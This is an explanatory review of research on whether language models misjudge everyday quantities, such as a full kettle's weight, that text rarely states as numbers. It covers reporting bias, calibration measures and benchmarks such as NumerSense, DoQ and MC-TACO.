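# Do language models misjudge quantities that text rarely states as numbers?

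## What does the question mean, and how could it be tested?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that continue text. People routinely ask them for numbers, such as the population of a country, the calories in a sandwich, or the time a coat of paint needs to dry. Writers have printed some of these figures many thousands of times, but they almost never state others, even for things they mention constantly. Novels and recipes are full of kettles, for example, but hardly any give the weight of a full one. It is an open question whether language models estimate the weight of a kettle worse than a frequently printed figure such as the population of France, and whether they also misjudge how unsure they should be. The answer affects how far people should trust a model's figure when they have no table to check it against, which is often when they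 ask for one.

### How a model produces a number

Training a language model begins with a pretraining corpus, a collection of web pages, books and articles that can run to trillions of words. The model processes the corpus as tokens (a word, part of a word, or a few digits) and at each position computes a probability for every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over many repetitions, the model learns grammar. Because facts often affect which word is likely to come next, it also learns many of them, such as the height of Everest, without anyone entering them in a table.

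Language models also write numbers one token at a time. Llama 3 writes 578 as a single token, while Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 write 5, then 7, then 8 (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*). Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), so they still need several tokens for longer numbers. A model that has just written "2" may be at the start of 2, 27 or 2,700. An extra or missing digit makes the answer wrong by about a factor of ten, while a wrong last digit hardly matters, but pretraining scores both errors only as badly predicted tokens.

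### What counts as stating a quantity

Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, distinguish a number, which has a magnitude, from the numeral that represents it on the page. Here, a numeral means digits, such as 12 or 3.5, while "twelve" is a number word. Both make a quantity explicit, whereas descriptions like "heavy" or "a short walk" fix no value. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) shows how loosely such descriptions constrain a number. It had a model turn ten words of intensity into a numerical allocation, with no other context. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all came out at 0.50 in all 30 runs, and "moderately" came out lower, at 0.45.

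A quantity is implicit if the corpus rarely or never states its value, however often it describes the thing. One cause is reporting bias, writers' habit of leaving out what readers already know. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that this is why "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". Some cases are borderline. A text that describes a kettle as "heavier than a bag of sugar" doesn't state the kettle's weight but does give a lower bound.

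### Two things called numerical calibration

People who say that a model is "well calibrated" about numbers may mean that its estimates are close to the true values or that its confidence is appropriate. These properties need separate measures.

Point accuracy is how close a single best estimate lies to the true value. For quantities of very different sizes the convenient measure is the log error:

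log error = log₁₀(estimate ÷ true value)

Suppose a bag of flour weighs 1.5 kg and a model answers 3 kg. The ratio of the answer to the true weight is 2, and the log error is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, 0.30. An answer of 0.75 kg gives −0.30, so doubling the true weight and halving it count as equally wrong. An answer ten times too high or too low has a log error of 1 or −1. Percentage errors lack this symmetry, because an underestimate of a weight can be at most 100% off, while an overestimate can be off by any percentage. When Spithourakis and Riedel tested a crude baseline that always guesses the median number on the numerals in scientific papers, its median error was about 99% and its mean error about 8,000%.

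In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024) measure only the size of the error. The 286 people in their first experiment guessed country populations with a typical error of 0.36 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.3. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) use signed error, which also shows whether an answer is too high or too low. They count an answer within 0.5, a factor of about three, as right to the order of magnitude, and anything beyond 2, a factor of a hundred, as catastrophic. A proper test needs both signed and unsigned error, since a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate average to a signed error of zero.

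Log error doesn't account for how much a quantity varies from case to case. An error of 0.1 (about 26%) is bad for a man's height, because adult heights vary little, but excellent for the time people take to tie a shoe, which varies severalfold. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a test built on statistics that are unlikely to be in print, adjusts for this by dividing the model's error by the error of an estimate made from five cases drawn at random from the population in question. A ratio below 1 means that the model's estimate was more accurate than the one from the small sample.

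In the strict sense, calibration concerns stated confidence. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human judgement, calls a person calibrated if 80% of the statements to which they give a probability of 0.8 turn out true in the long run. The person is overconfident if only 70% turn out true, and underconfident if 95% do.

For quantities, the experimenter asks the model for a range and a confidence level. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a calibrated model gives 100 ranges at 99% confidence, about 99 of them should contain the true value. If only 65 do, coverage is 65% and the model is badly overconfident. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports average coverage of 65% for several models on Fermi problems, which require estimating an answer, usually by combining better-known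 quantities. Coverage means little unless the experimenter also checks the width of the ranges, because a range as wide as "between a gram and a thousand tonnes" would contain the weight of any kettle.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the full kettle weighs 2.7 kg, an estimate of 2.4 kg with a range of 2.3 to 2.5 has a log error of only −0.05, but the range excludes the true weight. An estimate of 5 kg with a range of 1 to 10 has a larger log error, 0.27, but the range includes the true weight. Renda and colleagues ask models for whole probability distributions for this reason, and across six models they found only a weak relation between accuracy and confidence.

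### The grid and the prediction

Whether a thing is familiar and whether writers print its value are different matters, and crossing them gives four cases.

| | Writers often print the value | Writers rarely print the value |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar thing** | Population of France | Weight of a full kettle |
| **Obscure thing** | Atomic weight of hafnium, a metal rare in prose but present in every periodic table | Weight of a thurible, the swinging incense burner of some churches |

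These placements are guesses from everyday reading, not counts. "Often" is ambiguous, since it could mean how many times the value appears in the corpus or what share of the thing's mentions include the value. The two measures can rank two things differently only when one is mentioned more than the other, as with a famous thing and an obscure one, because the share is the count divided by the number of mentions.

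The hypothesis is a prediction about what happens along a row. At equal familiarity, quantities whose values writers rarely print will show larger log errors (ignoring the sign), or poorer coverage at the same stated confidence, than quantities whose values writers print often. For many quantities at once, the accuracy half can take the form of an equation:

|log error| = a + b · log(T) + c · log(V + 1)

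T is the number of times the thing appears in the corpus, and V is the number of times its value appears there; the added 1 allows for values that never appear. The hypothesis is that c is below zero. Comparing France with the thurible would not test this, because they differ in both T and V.

Accuracy could also fall while coverage held steady. If a model widened its ranges in step with its errors, the ranges would contain the true value as often as before, and a user who looked at them would not be misled.

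One reason to expect the prediction to hold is that text can show how objects compare in weight without giving the weights as numbers. *Metrics and Mappings* (Brown and Siegler, 1993) divides the knowledge people need for an estimate into metric knowledge, of how values in a domain are distributed, and mapping knowledge, of where one item stands relative to the others. Ordinary prose often supplies mapping knowledge. For example, descriptions of people lifting kettles with one hand and hiring movers for pianos show that pianos are heavier, but a reader needs figures to estimate either weight in kilograms. The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because printed weights for other kitchen objects might supply the scale for the kettle too.

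### Measuring the two sides of the grid

When a developer publishes the training text, researchers can measure T by counting mentions. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) indexed the complete corpus behind two of the open OLMo models, 7.4 trillion tokens, and counted the mentions of 2,000 named entities. V is harder to count, because a search for the kettle's weight has to catch "2.7 kg", "2,700 g" and "six pounds" but leave out the weight of the empty kettle in its box.

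When the training text is secret, researchers have to measure familiarity by proxy. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares Wikipedia page views with the probability that 22 models assign to a name, and reports an average rank correlation of 0.70. But proxies do not always agree, so two things matched on one may be badly mismatched on another. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), ESPN and Dell Technologies each have at least 15 incoming links in a network of verified facts but occur only once in the sampled Wikipedia text. Page views seem especially doubtful for household objects, since few people need to look up a kettle.

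Counting can show only a correlation, so a stronger test would change the training text itself. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how this can be done in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained small models from scratch and tested, among other things, whether the models could name the larger of two countries. They mixed sentences that correctly answered such comparisons into 1.1 billion tokens of training text. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the tokens, the models never learned to choose by true area. At 0.1%, they learned to do so after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1%, within the first 1,000.

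The same approach would work for the kettle. One could train two copies of a model on the same text, then add sentences that state an object's weight to one copy's text and an equal number of sentences that mention the object without a figure to the other's. This would keep familiarity with the object equal. However, models of the size that Chan and colleagues trained, 163 million parameters, did not learn the comparison from natural text alone, and a result at that size might not apply to the models people use.

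### What else could explain the results

Models may misjudge a quantity because its subject is obscure, and this is the easiest cause to mistake for an effect of text rarely stating the number. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models answer factual questions more accurately about entities that appear more often in their training text. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recovered 24.2% of the reference facts about little-known entities and 38.7% of those about well-known ones. If the rarely stated quantities in a benchmark belong mostly to obscure things, models would therefore do worse on them even if stating the number in text made no difference.

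Inference can instead hide a real effect, because a model may work out a quantity that text rarely states. For example, kettle makers print the capacity and the empty weight, and a litre of water weighs a kilogram, so a model can calculate the full weight by addition. Models may not need to write out the steps. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models trained further on data that only implied certain facts could then state those facts directly. The number of mentions can also be a clue. Chan and colleagues counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg, and across 215 countries and territories, mentions and area correlated at 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model that always picked the more-mentioned country would often be right about which is larger without using a figure for either area.

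A model may also have the size roughly right internally but go wrong in writing the numeral. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal states identified the larger number more than 90% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 50–70% of the time. This shows that information inside a model can fail to reach the answer, but it doesn't show that a model holds an internal estimate of the kettle's weight, because the numbers being compared were already in the question. *Benford's Curse* (2025) traces some wrong numbers to another fault in the writing, a bias toward digits that are common in training text. People have a similar weakness. In the second experiment by Kreis and colleagues, skill at placing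 numbers on a line predicted how well participants estimated populations, even after controlling for how much they had engaged with the topic.

The size of the numbers could also produce a false gap. All 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, a pattern called magnitude compression. The switch from overestimating to underestimating typically came near two million. Because household weights are smaller numbers than national populations, a test has to match the two columns of the grid for magnitude as well as familiarity.

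General overconfidence would lower coverage on every kind of quantity. People are overconfident too. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20 to 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Poor coverage on quantities that text rarely states is therefore not evidence for the hypothesis unless coverage is better on quantities that text often states. Detecting that difference can take many questions. With one range per quantity, a drop from 65% to 60% reaches twice its standard error only with about 750 quantities in each group. Epstein and colleagues had 500 test questions in all, and Renda and colleagues had 178 statistics.

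## Which quantities does ordinary text leave unstated?

The usual explanation of reporting bias comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who thought that speakers cooperate in conversation by following unwritten rules, or maxims. Two of these, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, are that a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more informative than that. Someone who asks a guest to fill the kettle has no reason to add that it will then weigh nearly three kilograms, because the guest will feel the weight when lifting it and probably doesn't care about the figure.

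### What writers skip

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured how far the frequency of things in text differs from their frequency in the world. They used phrase counts from about a trillion words of web pages, gathered around 2006. Phrases like "my head" and "her head" occurred 18.9 million times, while the same phrases with "spleen" occurred 47,216 times, though nearly everyone has one of each. "Murdered" was about four times as common as "breathed". Motorcycles crashed roughly 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled, yet the web pages mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

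These are counts of mentions, not of printed figures, but the paper's explanations apply to figures too. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that writers omit what everyone expects (such as a man having two legs), report what people value even when it is unsurprising, and omit even unusual facts if they are trivial. On this account, writers state the population of France because people care about it, but leave out the weight of a full kettle, the time it takes to butter a slice of toast, the number of coats on a hallway hook, and the force needed to close a fridge because these hardly ever matter.

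Which quantities go unstated also depends on the kind of writing. A novelist has no reason to give a kettle's weight, but a shop may list it to calculate postage. A corpus with many shop pages therefore omits fewer quantities than a corpus of novels. Researchers have found enough measurements on the web to compile a large dataset of them, Distributions over Quantities.

Photo captions give more direct evidence about numbers, because a researcher can check what the writer could see. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, only about 1.7% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge set of captioned images from the web, include a count of something visible in the picture. The paper also reports an experiment in which people captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 23 of the captions included a count, compared with between 38 and 43 when the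 instructions asked for counts. The ordinary captions therefore left out counts that people could see.

The researchers then trained an existing image-and-text model further on about 26,000 examples. The model counted correctly in 54.4% of test images when 39% of the examples involved counting, and in 50.7% when 7% did. This is close to a direct test of the hypothesis, since it varies how often the training data states a number. But the test had only 507 images, so some of the 3.7-point gain could be luck. It also measured how well the model counts objects in a picture, and a model can't work out a quantity such as a kettle's weight by counting.

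### Colour as a test case

Colour is a convenient property for studying reporting bias, because people agree on the typical colours of many objects and rarely mention them. In Google Books, for example, mentions of green bananas outnumber mentions of yellow ones by more than four to one. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) compared human judgements, text and models on the colours of 521 common objects. Crowdworkers rated how often each object comes in each of eleven colours, and the researchers treated the average ratings as the truth. For text, they counted phrases in which a colour word comes directly before the object's name. For models, they used sentences such as "Most bananas are …" and recorded the probability the model gave each colour.

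Text mentions an object's colour less often when the object has one typical colour. Such objects, like carrots, had a colour word in front of them in 5.6% of their mentions, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. The colour that text mentioned most was the right one for only 44% of the single-colour objects. The language models of the time (GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT) did no better, at 34% to 43%. They seem to have learned the distortion from text, since their predictions had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the text counts but only 0.40 to 0.43 with human ratings.

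Paik and colleagues also conclude that models struggle most with single-colour objects. This is the hypothesis applied to colour, since writers omit the colour of these objects but state the colour of objects that vary. The support for it is weak. The correlation with human ratings was 0.40 for single-colour objects and 0.43 for any-colour ones, a difference of only about one standard error given how much the objects vary.

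Training on images seemed to help. The researchers tested CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP can't complete sentences, so they trained a small network to predict colours from each model's internal states. Predictions for new objects correlated with human ratings at 0.64 for CLIP and at 0.54 to 0.55 for the text-only models. But CLIP had also learned from different text, so the pictures may not explain the whole difference.

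In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training pairs of models on identical text, with pictures for one model and blank placeholders for the other. The two kinds of model had nearly equal average scores on 15 text benchmarks. In the largest pair, pictures helped most consistently with written problems about locating objects, finding routes and planning. The gains were less consistent for physical common sense, the category closest to estimating a kettle's weight. This isn't very surprising, since a photograph shows how big a kettle is but not how heavy.

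Larger models did far better, even though they learned from text alone. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the colour test on several sizes of GPT-3 and PaLM. With five worked examples in the prompt, the smallest GPT-3 named the right colour for 20% of the single-colour objects and the largest for 82%. PaLM's accuracy rose from 53% to 81% with model size, and its predictions moved closer to human ratings and further from the text counts. An earlier test, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), covered shape, material and size as well as colour. Liu and colleagues describe it as finding no benefit from larger models, but the models it compared were all small compared with GPT-3.

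The text must therefore have conveyed that bananas are yellow, even if "yellow" seldom came right before "banana". Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the large models inferred the color or remembered longer passages that state it.

Colour is only an analogy for quantity. A model that picks one of eleven colours at random is right 9% of the time and needs no units or sense of scale, whereas a weight can be any number of kilograms. Text about bananas also states some colours, though often the wrong ones, but text about kettles may state no weight.

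Text can leave out ordinary quantities, just as it rarely mentions that bananas are yellow. Newspapers print the weights of prize pumpkins but not of supermarket ones, so a model that relied on news reports would overestimate the weight of a typical pumpkin. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found a similar pattern for actions, outcomes and properties. The models they tested partly made up for what text omits, but overestimated how plausible very rare things are. If the few printed values of a quantity are all exceptional, a model's estimates may therefore err mostly in one direction.

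### An argument that the loss is permanent

Larger models recovered the colours, but Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that no amount of scale will be enough for numbers. An analyst might summarise a numerical record, such as an insurer's table of claims, by writing that losses developed badly. Nobody can rebuild the table from that sentence, and the authors argue that a model trained on such sentences can't either.

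The proof combines two standard results from information theory. Under the data-processing inequality, processing a description can't add information about the thing described. Anyone who is still very unsure of an answer after reading the description must then get it wrong at least a certain share of the time, by Fano's inequality.

Put together, these mean that if a description leaves more than one bit of uncertainty about an answer, every model that depends on the description alone will sometimes be wrong. (One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and sixteen equally likely answers amount to four bits.) The minimum error rate is the same for a small model and a huge one:

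P(error) ≥ (η − 1) ÷ log₂(m − 1)

Here η is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, and m is the number of possible answers. Suppose a full kettle could have any of 65 weights, and the text narrows these to 16 equally likely ones. Then η is 4, and any model must be wrong at least (4 − 1)/log₂(64) = 1/2 of the time. The best guess would be wrong 15 times out of 16, so the bound is correct but loose. It rules nothing out when η is 1 or less. The paper states the bound for m ≥ 2, but the formula divides by zero when m = 2.

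All three authors have ties to Duo Dimensio, a company that develops what it calls Large Quantitative Models. These models learn directly from tables and other records, and the paper promotes them as the alternative to language models for high-stakes numerical decisions. This doesn't affect the mathematics, which is textbook material, but it is doubtful how much the mathematics implies about language models.

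The formula treats every inexact answer as equally wrong. If the 16 remaining weights are spread evenly between 2.4 and 3.0 kg, a model that answers 2.7 kg will almost never be exactly right, but its log error will never exceed about 0.05, which is accurate enough for most people who ask what a kettle weighs.

The formula also sets no limit on coverage. A model in the same position could give a range of 2.4 to 3.0 kg and be right every time. Vandeventer and colleagues argue separately that a model's stated confidence is also generated text, so it need not match how often the model is right.

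The biggest difficulty is that, for a language model, the "description" is the entire corpus. The analyst's sentence doesn't contain the claims table, but the insurer's annual report might. The bound applies only to what is missing from all the documents taken together, which is much harder to establish than a gap in one of them. The colour results show how easily one can get this wrong. If the phrase counts were the limit of what text contains, accuracy would have been about 44%, but the largest models reached more than 80%.

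Vandeventer and colleagues answer the hope that scale will solve the problem by pointing out that a larger model can't recover what nobody encoded, but this doesn't establish which quantities nobody encoded. They come closer to a concession on tools, agreeing that a model can look figures up in a database but crediting the database with the answer.

### What text implies without stating

Much of what writers leave out still affects what they write. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and that "I hadn't slept in days" suggests people normally sleep at least once a day, a rate the sentence doesn't state. In *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, Gordon and Schubert (2012) used patterns in text to sort everyday events into rough frequency categories.

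Verbs carry similar information about size and weight. For example, "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler. In *VERB PHYSICS*, Forbes and Choi (2017) built a system that combines such clues with a small number of human judgements. It correctly judged whether one object was heavier than another, lighter or about the same for 76% of the test pairs, compared with 55% for always giving the most common answer. The system predates models on the scale of GPT-3 by years, and it outputs only an ordering, with no figures in kilograms.

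Text may also be better at showing what is possible than what is typical. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models on pairs of sentences. The models nearly always rated "The teacher bought the laptop" as more probable than "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less reliable when both events could happen but one was more likely, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation, since writers describe unlikely events more often than they happen, but almost never describe impossible ones. If the same holds for quantities, models should be good at ruling out absurd weights for an object and worse at choosing among reasonable ones.

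When the clues contain numerals, a model can sometimes infer the missing value quite precisely. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 was trained on distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away. It could then identify City 50337 as Paris, though no training example stated this. The model had about 5,000 relevant measurements for each hidden city, yet *Connecting the Dots* still describes the ability as unreliable. Ordinary text does not contain thousands of sentences comparing one kettle's weight with that of other objects.

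### How heavy is a full kettle?

Indirect evidence can put a lower limit on the weight of a full kettle. Suppose a shop page gives the kettle's capacity as 1.7 litres. At a kilogram per litre, the water weighs 1.7 kg, so the kettle and water together weigh more than that.

The upper limit has to come from sentences about people using kettles. "She lifted the kettle" implies only that the kettle is lighter than she is, so perhaps under 70 kg. "She lifted the kettle with one hand and filled three cups" implies a much lower limit, perhaps 5 kg. If a model has only the lower and upper limits to go on, answering with their geometric mean, the square root of their product, minimizes its largest possible log error.

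| Evidence | Possible weight | Best single guess | Largest possible log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, and a person can lift it | 1.7–70 kg | 10.9 kg | 0.81 |
| Capacity, and a person can pour from it with one hand | 1.7–5 kg | 2.9 kg | 0.23 |
| Capacity, and a printed empty weight of 1.0 kg | 2.7 kg | 2.7 kg | 0 |

With the one-handed sentence, the guess is wrong by at most a factor of 1.7, and if the kettle really weighs 2.7 kg, the guess is only 8% too high. The 5 kg limit is the least certain part of the calculation. Sentences about pouring tea don't mention 5 kg, so a model would have to get it from things people hold in one hand whose weights appear in print, such as dumbbells or bottles of milk.

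Text rarely states the weight of a full kettle as a number, but a model's training text probably contains enough clues to estimate it well. Only testing the model can show whether it combines those clues.

Other implicit quantities are much harder to infer. No label or law of physics gives the time it takes to tie a shoe. If a character stops to tie a shoe and then runs to catch up with friends, tying it presumably took between 2 and 200 seconds. The best guess from those limits is 20 seconds, which could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. If the hypothesis is true, the effect should therefore be clearer for shoelaces than for kettles, and averaging results for the two could hide it.

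## Do models know the size, weight, duration and number of familiar things?

Since about 2019, researchers have tested language models on everyday quantities that most adults can state or estimate, such as the number of legs on a bird, the weight of a dog and the length of a speech. Most of the published scores are for models several generations old, so they are weak evidence about the chatbots people use in 2026. The design of the tests matters more here than the scores, because some tests could not have detected a difference between quantities that appear often in text and those that appear rarely.

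### Counting legs and wheels

*Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced NumerSense, a test of small counts. The researchers took sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of everyday facts contributed by the public, and hid the number word in each. The model had to fill the gap in sentences such as "A bird usually has … legs" with "no", "zero" or a number word from "one" to "ten".

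Three people working from memory got 89.7% of a sample right by majority vote, and three others with access to Wikipedia got 96.3%. BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018 that learned by filling in hidden words, got 37.6%. The best model, RoBERTa-Large, reached 54.1% after further training on about 10,500 similar sentences.

BERT-Large predicted that birds have four legs. When Lin and colleagues replaced "bird" with 1,000 random words, the model still gave "four" an average probability of 39%, twice that of "two". Its answer seems to have depended more on the word "legs" than on the animal. We would expect this if writers seldom mention that a bird has two legs, but it would also happen if the model ignored the subject of the sentence.

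NumerSense also includes facts that text states very often, such as the seven days in a week. If seeing a number often helped models a lot, they should have done well on those facts and badly on facts about birds. Lin and colleagues instead found that models did poorly in every category, from household objects to units of measurement. This is only slight evidence against the hypothesis, because nobody sorted the sentences by how often text gives the answer.

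Scores then rose quickly. The top entry on the USC INK Lab's leaderboard, from September 2021, scored 79.2%. It uses T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, and the method from *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021), in which a model first writes up to 20 statements relevant to the question. T5 alone scored 70.2%. In *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023), GPT-3 scored 45% and the ChatGPT of the time scored 79%.

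We found no NumerSense score for a model from 2025 or 2026, but models have improved so much since 2023 that the remaining ten-point gap to human performance has probably closed. Some of the test's answers are also debatable, since a majority of three people disagreed with the answer key on about one sentence in ten.

Newer tests have not replaced it. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) surveys recent benchmarks of basic number skills, such as finding numbers in a passage and working with fractions or scientific notation. The questions mostly supply the numbers, so a model could get a perfect score without knowing facts such as how many legs an animal has.

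A perfect NumerSense score would be little evidence that a model knows how much a kettle weighs. The test marks "four" and "ten" as equally wrong for the number of legs on a bird, although the log errors are 0.30 and 0.70. Nearly all the answers also lie between one and ten, so a model can hardly be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is the kind of error that matters most for weights.

### Weighing a dog with web pages

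Dogs vary in size and weight, so a model's estimates need to be checked against a range of values rather than a single number. In *How Large Are Lions?*, Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) collected such values from the web in a dataset called Distributions over Quantities (DoQ). Their program searched billions of English web pages for measurements with units, converted them to standard units, and linked each to nearby nouns, verbs and adjectives. For "lion", the dataset lists all the masses that appeared near the word, from which one can take a median or a range.

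The program doesn't check that a measurement describes the noun. One of the sentences that supplied a mass is about a judo championship, where "73 kg" is a men's weight class. To see how much this matters, Elazar and colleagues turned the median for each of 1,271 items into a range between the nearest powers of ten and asked people whether the range was typical. For example, the median for a car's speed was 99.7 km/h, so the range was 10 to 100 km/h. People accepted 79% of the ranges for length but only 61% of those for mass.

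Raters in India accepted 58% of the price ranges, while raters in the United States accepted 76%. For example, the Indian raters said a suit could not cost between $1,000 and $10,000, but the American raters all said it could.

*Do Language Embeddings capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) used DoQ to test models on mass, length and price. BERT can't easily write out a weight, so the researchers gave it sentences such as "The dog is heavy" and trained a simple classifier to predict the dog's mass from the model's internal state, a method they call scalar probing. The classifier chose among twelve ranges, each ten times higher than the last, and an answer counted as right if it matched the range that DoQ listed most often. For a dog, most of the masses in DoQ lie between 10 and 100 kg.

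The classifier chose the right range of mass for 33% of nouns when it used BERT's internal states, compared with 15% for a baseline that gave every noun the same prediction. ELMo, an older model that builds words from their letters, scored 36%. There is no human score for this test, so Zhang and colleagues use a ceiling of 53.7% and conclude that the best models get about halfway from the baseline to that ceiling.

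That ceiling is too low. It is the score of a system that picks a mass at random from DoQ's list for each noun, but a system that always picked the most common range would score 100%. BERT covers only about a fifth of the distance to 100%.

A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the work suggests that a model learns the scale of "elephants" partly from numerals next to the word, as on a web page that says African elephants weigh from 5,000 to more than 14,000 pounds. If so, models should learn a less accurate scale for nouns that rarely appear beside a measurement, which is the hypothesis in question. But the experiment that followed changed how numbers were written in the training text, not how often they appeared.

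### Writing numbers differently

Numbers of different sizes can look much alike in ordinary digits, as 900 and 9,000 do. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a new version of BERT, NumBERT, on text in which every number was in scientific notation. For example, 314.1 became the digits 3141, a marker, and the exponent 2, which directly shows that the number is in the hundreds.

The benefit depended on the measure. NumBERT chose the right range of mass for 32% of nouns, slightly below BERT. But its wrong answers were less far off by earth mover's distance, which penalises a prediction more the further it lies from the reference (0.057, compared with 0.062 for BERT). NumBERT also did better on two datasets that don't take their answers from DoQ. It correctly judged which of two objects was bigger, heavier or otherwise greater in 76% of cases, compared with 71% for BERT, and put 18% of Amazon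 products in the right price range, compared with 14%.

In *Predicting Numerals in Natural Language Text Using a Language Model*, Sakamoto and Aizawa (2021) found a similar trade-off without changing the notation. They changed the training penalty so that, when the numeral in the text was 10, answering 9 was penalized less than answering 1. The model's numerical errors shrank, but it gave the exact numeral less often.

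Changing the vocabulary worked better. In *Estimating Numbers without Regression*, Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan (2023) gave BERT tokens that each stand for a range of numbers, such as 100 to 1,000, and trained it to fill in missing numbers.

| How the model writes the number | Right order of magnitude, financial news | Right order of magnitude, scientific articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 64% | 68% |
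| Separate digits | 52% | 55% |
| Scientific notation | 53% | 71% |
| One token per range | 74% | 81% |
| Extra component that outputs a continuous value | 75% | 81% |

The range tokens did about as well as rebuilding part of the model, but they lose precision, since a model with one token for 100 to 1,000 can't distinguish 200 from 600.

Thawani and colleagues then used 510 facts from people's solutions to Fermi problems, such as the volume of a tennis ball, to test the models trained on financial news. Models using ordinary tokens got the order of magnitude right for 26% of the facts, and models using range tokens for 32%, each with a margin of about five points. So a better way of writing numbers fixed only a small part of the problem.

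The models had been trained on financial news but not on household facts, which could explain the whole drop from 74% on news to 32% on tennis balls and similar objects. The drop would also be expected if models misjudge quantities that text rarely states as numbers, because newspapers print share prices daily but almost never print the volume of a ball.

### How long does a speech last?

People rarely write down how long ordinary events take. Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues built a test of such knowledge, MC-TACO, in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (2019). One question is how long the chairman of the company Ratners spoke when he commented on a business deal. The model judges separately whether each possible answer is plausible. It should accept thirty minutes and one hour and reject twenty seconds and nine hours, but BERT failed to distinguish one hour from nine.

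Only 440 of the 1,893 questions are about duration. The rest ask how often things happen, when, in what order, and whether a state will last. A model gets credit for a question only if it judges every candidate answer correctly. BERT did so for 39.6% of the questions, and for 42.7% when a program first converted times to convenient units (for example, 30 months to 2.5 years). The human score, 75.8%, comes from one expert who answered 100 questions.

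MC-TACO's answer key comes from human judgments, so it can include durations that no text states. Four crowdworkers judged each candidate answer, and Zhou and colleagues kept only those on which all four agreed. This also removed borderline answers, so a model can pass with a very rough sense of time. *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reprints a question whose options include "2,000 hours" and "2,000 years", which differ by a factor of almost 9,000.

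Newer models do better on these questions. In *TComQA*, Nair, Sankar and Pal (2025) had models write their own answers to 150 MC-TACO questions, 30 of each kind, and asked experts to judge them. Llama 2, a 2023 model they had trained further on MC-TACO, gave acceptable answers to 27 of the 30 duration questions. BERT did so for 17 and NumBERT for 11, so scientific notation didn't help here. These scores aren't comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, because producing one acceptable answer is easier than judging every candidate answer correctly.

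In Nair and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 did best on questions about duration and worst on questions about the order of events. These results don't show that models struggle with time because text seldom mentions it explicitly, as the paper says. Each category had 30 questions, so the difference of four answers between them could easily be chance.

*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests models from 2025 on a related task, using tweets and their photographs. The model has to judge whether the tweet's author will stay in the tagged city for less than a day, 1 to 30 days, or longer. In one example, the author has been kayaking in Morro Bay, seen sea lions and gone back for clam chowder, which suggests a short visit. The researchers removed tweets that state a duration.

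On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model, GLM-4V, scored 0.86, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and human crowdworkers scored 0.37. The answer key combines the crowdworkers' labels with those of four models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, were among the stronger models tested. The scores therefore don't show that models understand holidays twice as well as people do.

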